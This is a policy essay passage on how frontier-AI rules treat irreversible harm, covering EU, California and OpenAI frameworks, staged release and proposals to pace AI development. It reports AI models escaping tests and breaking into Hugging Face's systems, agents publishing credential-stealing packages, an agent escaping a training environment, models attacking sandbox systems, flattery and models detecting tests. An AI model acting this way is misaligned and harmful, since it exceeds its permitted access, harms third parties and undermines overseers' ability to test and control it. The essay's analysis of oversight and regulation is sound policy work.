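Governments could end the use of leaded petrol and CFCs because they could regulate a few producers, find substitutes and measure the harm. They could also regulate hosted frontier models through a few producers, since only a handful of companies can train them and they run in large data centres that officials can find. In one respect these models are easier to withdraw than CFCs, because a developer can shut down every copy it hosts, while old refrigerators keep leaking CFCs for years.

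Open-weight models are much harder to withdraw than CFCs, because anyone who has a model can copy it. The owner of a refrigerator could not use the gas inside it to make more. Trade restrictions would do little to stop copies of a model from spreading, because people can send them abroad over the internet.

Any single AI model has many substitutes, since an older version or a rival can usually do most of the same work. For AI as a whole, the substitute is often a person who can do the job without it. A hospital could avoid the CFC makers' mistake of neglecting substitutes by having its doctors regularly work without AI, though they would work more slowly and might miss some diagnoses.

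AI's harms are harder to measure than those of lead, which doctors could track with blood tests. OpenAI could monitor how people used the update that made its model flatter them and find the fault in a weekend, but nobody receives usage data from every copy of an open model. A gradual loss of human influence would be even harder to detect, because researchers have no agreed way to measure it and no unaffected country for comparison.

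The companies' interests also matter, as they did for General Motors and DuPont. AI developers often withdraw old models because they have newer ones to sell, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o after nearly all its customers had stopped using it. A developer that had to withdraw its best model with no successor ready would lose far more, and so would the customers who relied on it for their work.

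## How rules for frontier AI take reversibility into account

Most rules for frontier AI sort harms by size, and few distinguish harms that can be repaired from those that can't. The table compares four of the main texts: the European Union's AI Act, its accompanying code of practice, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and California's frontier AI law, SB 53.

| Text | Words about reversibility | What the developer has to do |
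|---|---|---|
| AI Act | "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure | Report the incident |
| EU Code of Practice | "difficult or impossible to reverse", as one sign of a systemic risk | Assess the risk and reduce it before going further |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | "Instantaneous or irremediable", as one of five criteria | Add safeguards before release, and for the most dangerous models during development |
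| SB 53 | None in its definition of catastrophic risk | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents |

### Europe's rules

Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, counts only if it is both serious and irreversible. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

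A regulator who wanted to prevent permanent harm would also want to hear about accidents that people can still put right, because they are the least harmful way to learn about worse ones. Suppose an AI system blacked out a city for a day before engineers restored the power. If nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report because the disruption was reversible.

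Reversibility is more useful in Article 7 of the Act, which concerns particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. When the Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list, it must ask whether the results are "easily corrigible or reversible", and it may not treat harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easy to reverse.

Companies can sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. To judge whether any other danger might be systemic, they consider several factors, including how fast it would spread and whether it would be hard to reverse. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) explains that they must then define measurable levels of each risk, including at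 least one that the model has not yet reached. If the risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it before they continue, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

The Code also gives a company two days to report an irreversible disruption of infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death. A death cannot be undone, yet its deadline is the longest of the three, so the deadlines probably reflect how many other people may still be in danger.

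In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* doubts that the Act's own definition required this, because "property" there seems to mean physical objects and the models damaged none. The Commission's guidelines and the Code both add serious cybersecurity breaches to the definition, but neither is binding. OpenAI did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded a public library of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials.

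### California counts deaths and dollars

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could pose such a risk, but they choose the thresholds themselves.

Because the law's reporting rule depends only on severity, a harm can become permanent before anyone has to report it. According to LawAI, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft causes death or bodily injury. But nobody can recall a stolen copy, so the developer permanently loses control on the day of the theft, perhaps months before anyone is hurt. If the developer reported the theft that day, hospitals and banks would have those months to prepare.

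California's governor has ordered officials to recommend changes to the law. LawAI wants developers to report stolen weights, autonomous cyberattacks and escapes from their controls as soon as they happen, even if no one has been harmed. It also wants them to report near misses. Developers can observe these events, so they would not first have to judge how much the events had increased the risk of a catastrophe.

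Duseja goes further and proposes an explicit legal threshold for irreversibility. If a product did repairable harm, the ordinary remedies would apply. If the harm was permanent but local, the company would be liable even if it had been careful. If the harm could be permanent and widespread, the company would have to build in precautions beforehand, such as human oversight that inspectors could trace. Governments would deal with mass job losses through economic policy.

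This would match the remedy to the harm better than counting deaths does, but officials would have to decide in advance which harms were permanent. Duseja's main examples are misinformation, defamation and job losses, and people reasonably disagree about how well a society recovers from any of them.

### OpenAI's test for irreparable harm

OpenAI gives special attention to a dangerous ability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm is "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI means that the harm is felt at once, or becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. A sudden harm therefore qualifies even if people could repair it later. With either kind of harm, the company could not wait for it to appear and then correct its mistake.

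Three abilities met OpenAI's criteria in 2025: helping make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. The company removed persuasion from the list because it did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

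A gradual loss of human influence would also be hard to fit into the framework, because a risk has to meet all five criteria. The loss might well be irremediable, but researchers have no agreed way to measure it.

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each kind of ability. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. The company may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, but it must announce the change, remain more careful than the rival, and judge that the overall risk has not meaningfully increased.

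The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the policy "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. Other companies make no stronger commitments. METR compared twelve such policies in December 2025 and found that nine had conditions for stopping a release and eight for stopping development.

### The first model at the Critical level

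OpenAI had to apply these rules in August 2026. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It had also just dealt with the break-in at Hugging Face. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in part of its training and said its largest planned training run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level, and released the model to selected organisations two days later.

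OpenAI used the time to isolate its test environments more strictly from the internet and to begin monitoring far more of its models' activity. The monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covered. OpenAI also ran tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its previous model, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of these tests, while Astra never did.

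Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting past the refusals in eight attempts. OpenAI would then have to rely on its other safeguards to catch the attacker.

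The policy slowed OpenAI down, at some cost. But OpenAI wrote the new safety requirements itself, decided that it had met them, and released the model 27 days after raising the alarm. Some work on Astra continued throughout. In August OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but in September it was still using the 2025 thresholds.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer that isn't sure a model is safe can give it to a few users first and widen access later. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and repair flaws in their software. On 9 June it launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. The announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, described safeguards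 that passed some requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic hosts its models, so it could have released Mythos Preview to everyone and switched it off if criminals misused it. But the criminals would have kept any software flaws they had found and any data they had stolen. Anthropic instead started with limited access, which it could widen at any time.

The two-month delay was most useful to organisations that could repair their software quickly. A small hospital would probably be slower, and would also be less likely to get early access. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review by Epoch AI, found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. So the programme may have helped defenders less than Anthropic hoped, though the danger from attackers was real.

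A developer also learns little about misuse from a restricted release, because trusted organisations have no reason to misuse the model. The developer can find out whether the safeguards block legitimate work and whether the model behaves badly. To learn how well the safeguards resist criminals, the developer has to pay people to attack the safeguards or wait until criminals have access to the model.

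OpenAI's stages for Astra were much shorter. Paying customers would get the model "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A stage that lasts a few days can expose an obvious fault, but it gives defenders hardly any time to make repairs. OpenAI withheld Astra's strongest hacking abilities for longer from all but a small group of testers. The company acknowledged that this would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

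Staged release resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, except that the company sets its own limit. In their model, the firm is more eager to continue than society is, so they want a regulator to set the limit. Rivals also limit how long a stage can usefully last. By September, a Chinese open model was about as good as Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks, so keeping Mythos Preview private could not have protected anyone from that ability for much more than five months.

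A developer cannot release open weights in stages in this way, because it cannot withdraw them once a single copy is public. OpenAI's framework partly accounts for this. Under the framework, releasing a model's weights can trigger a new assessment even if the company has already assessed the hosted version, and testers should retrain the model as an outsider might.

### Three proposals to slow down

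In the second half of 2026, employees and leaders of AI companies asked for an industry-wide slowdown. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the US government. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, puts the number at 1,134. The employees asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research.

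The employees wanted governments to be able to slow AI research, even if they never did. If nobody used the tools for doing this, governments would have wasted only the money spent on developing them. The letter did not delay any research, so the useful question at this stage is the technical one of whether one country can check that another has slowed its research. Nobody could order a halt until governments had agreed on who should have that power.

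Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more definite proposal in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He had already complained in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that political institutions moved far too slowly for AI. He opposes a general pause, but the law he outlined would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company with a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

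A mistake could become hard to correct once a model helps design its successor. If the model had a hidden fault, it might pass the fault on or make it harder to detect. During the wait, evaluators could examine the model before it influences the next one.

Developers can do a good deal of testing in three months. OpenAI's staff noticed within two days that an update had made their model flatter users, and the company rebuilt many of its security controls in a few weeks. But three months is too short to find out whether people are losing skills they will need later, and testers would learn little about a fault that nobody knew how to test for. Amodei's case for a wait therefore depends on how good the tests are, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

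How much the rule would slow progress depends on how often companies build much stronger models. Suppose a company would otherwise build one every 180 days and could do no useful work on the next one during the wait. The wait would add 60 to 90 days, so each model would take 240 to 270 days and the company's pace would fall by a quarter to a third. If AI research had doubled the old pace, as METR estimates for Anthropic, the company would still be moving 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as before. The effect would be smaller in practice because engineers could do some work during the wait without the new model.

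In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, instead of a fixed wait. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

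To decide when a model has reached a limit, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. If a model gives the words that actually come next in a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

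perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower scores. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and gives a single number, which would make a limit easy to write down.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

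OpenAI's proposal is clearer than Amodei's about what developers should learn before they continue, since they would have to show that they could still monitor their models. It is much less clear about who could order a halt. Under Amodei's plan, the government could stop a training run even if the company objected. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if they did not.

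A wait that applied only in the United States would also give rivals elsewhere time to catch up. In early December the best Chinese open model was 93 days behind the best public closed models, so a 90-day delay could erase almost all of that lead. The real lead is probably longer, because American companies keep stronger models private. They could also still sell their existing models during the wait. Even so, they would have good reason to resist a longer delay unless Chinese developers accepted one too. OpenAI makes a similar argument for shared rules. It says it paused work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, "at a real competitive cost".

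### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. Regulatory capture means that firms shape the rules they are subject to for their own benefit, often by making it harder for smaller firms to compete.

Some parts of the plan would favor large companies, whatever Amodei intended. A large company can easily afford risk assessments and resident evaluators. Two weeks before publishing its proposal for limits, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was already bringing in assessors from four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research. A law requiring such assessments would therefore cost OpenAI little extra, while a new rival would have to arrange them from scratch. Lawmakers could reduce this advantage by exempting companies whose models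 are well behind the frontier, or by paying for the evaluators with public money.

The charge fits the waiting period and the capability limits less well. Only a company with an unusually strong model would have to wait, while companies with weaker models could keep working. A fixed capability limit would hold back the leaders most, since they would reach it first. The leaders might still prefer a shared limit over an expensive race, and customers would then have less choice. But Amodei's commercial motives, like those of the dairy farmers who attacked margarine, do not show whether his warning is true.

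### Whether the rules could be undone

The recent history of the EU's AI Act is some evidence against the worry that a badly designed AI rule would be hard to remove. When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, its main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. It also tightened the Act by banning AI apps that make fake nude images of people.

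But these duties were easy to postpone because they had not yet begun. Few companies had organised their business around them, and the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. A rule that has been in force for years is harder to remove, because auditors and evaluators earn their living from it and firms that have paid to comply do not want new competitors to avoid the expense. The American ban on food additives that cause cancer in animals dates from 1958 and still applies, although Congress exempted pesticide residues from it in 1996.

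Changing a rule at the last moment puts companies that prepared for it at a disadvantage. Those that had prepared for August 2026 had spent money sooner than they needed to, while the others lost nothing by waiting. More companies may hold off before the next deadline to see whether the EU postpones it again.

Companies can change their own policies even more easily. All twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for updates. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, complained on X that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. He was still glad that the company had updated it. So far, rules for frontier AI have been easy to loosen, though none has been in force long enough to become entrenched.

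Lawmakers can plan for revision when they write a rule. A review clause requires officials to reconsider the rule on a set date, but the rule stays in force until somebody changes it. The AI Act as adopted requires the Commission to evaluate the whole law every four years, which is a long time in AI. California's SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of covered models and developers. LawAI also proposes letting state officials add new kinds of reportable incident without waiting for another law.

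Under a sunset clause, a rule expires on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. This prevents rules from staying in force merely through neglect, but the results depend heavily on politics. In 2008, the US Congress passed a surveillance power, Section 702, with an expiry date, then renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Congress let its 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expire after ten years.

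Which clause is better depends on what could happen if a useful rule lapsed by accident. If a duty to file reports expired and lawmakers restored it a year later, they would have lost a year's reports. But if a ban on publishing the weights of models that could help someone make a biological weapon lapsed for even a week, a company could lawfully publish such weights, and restoring the ban would not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.
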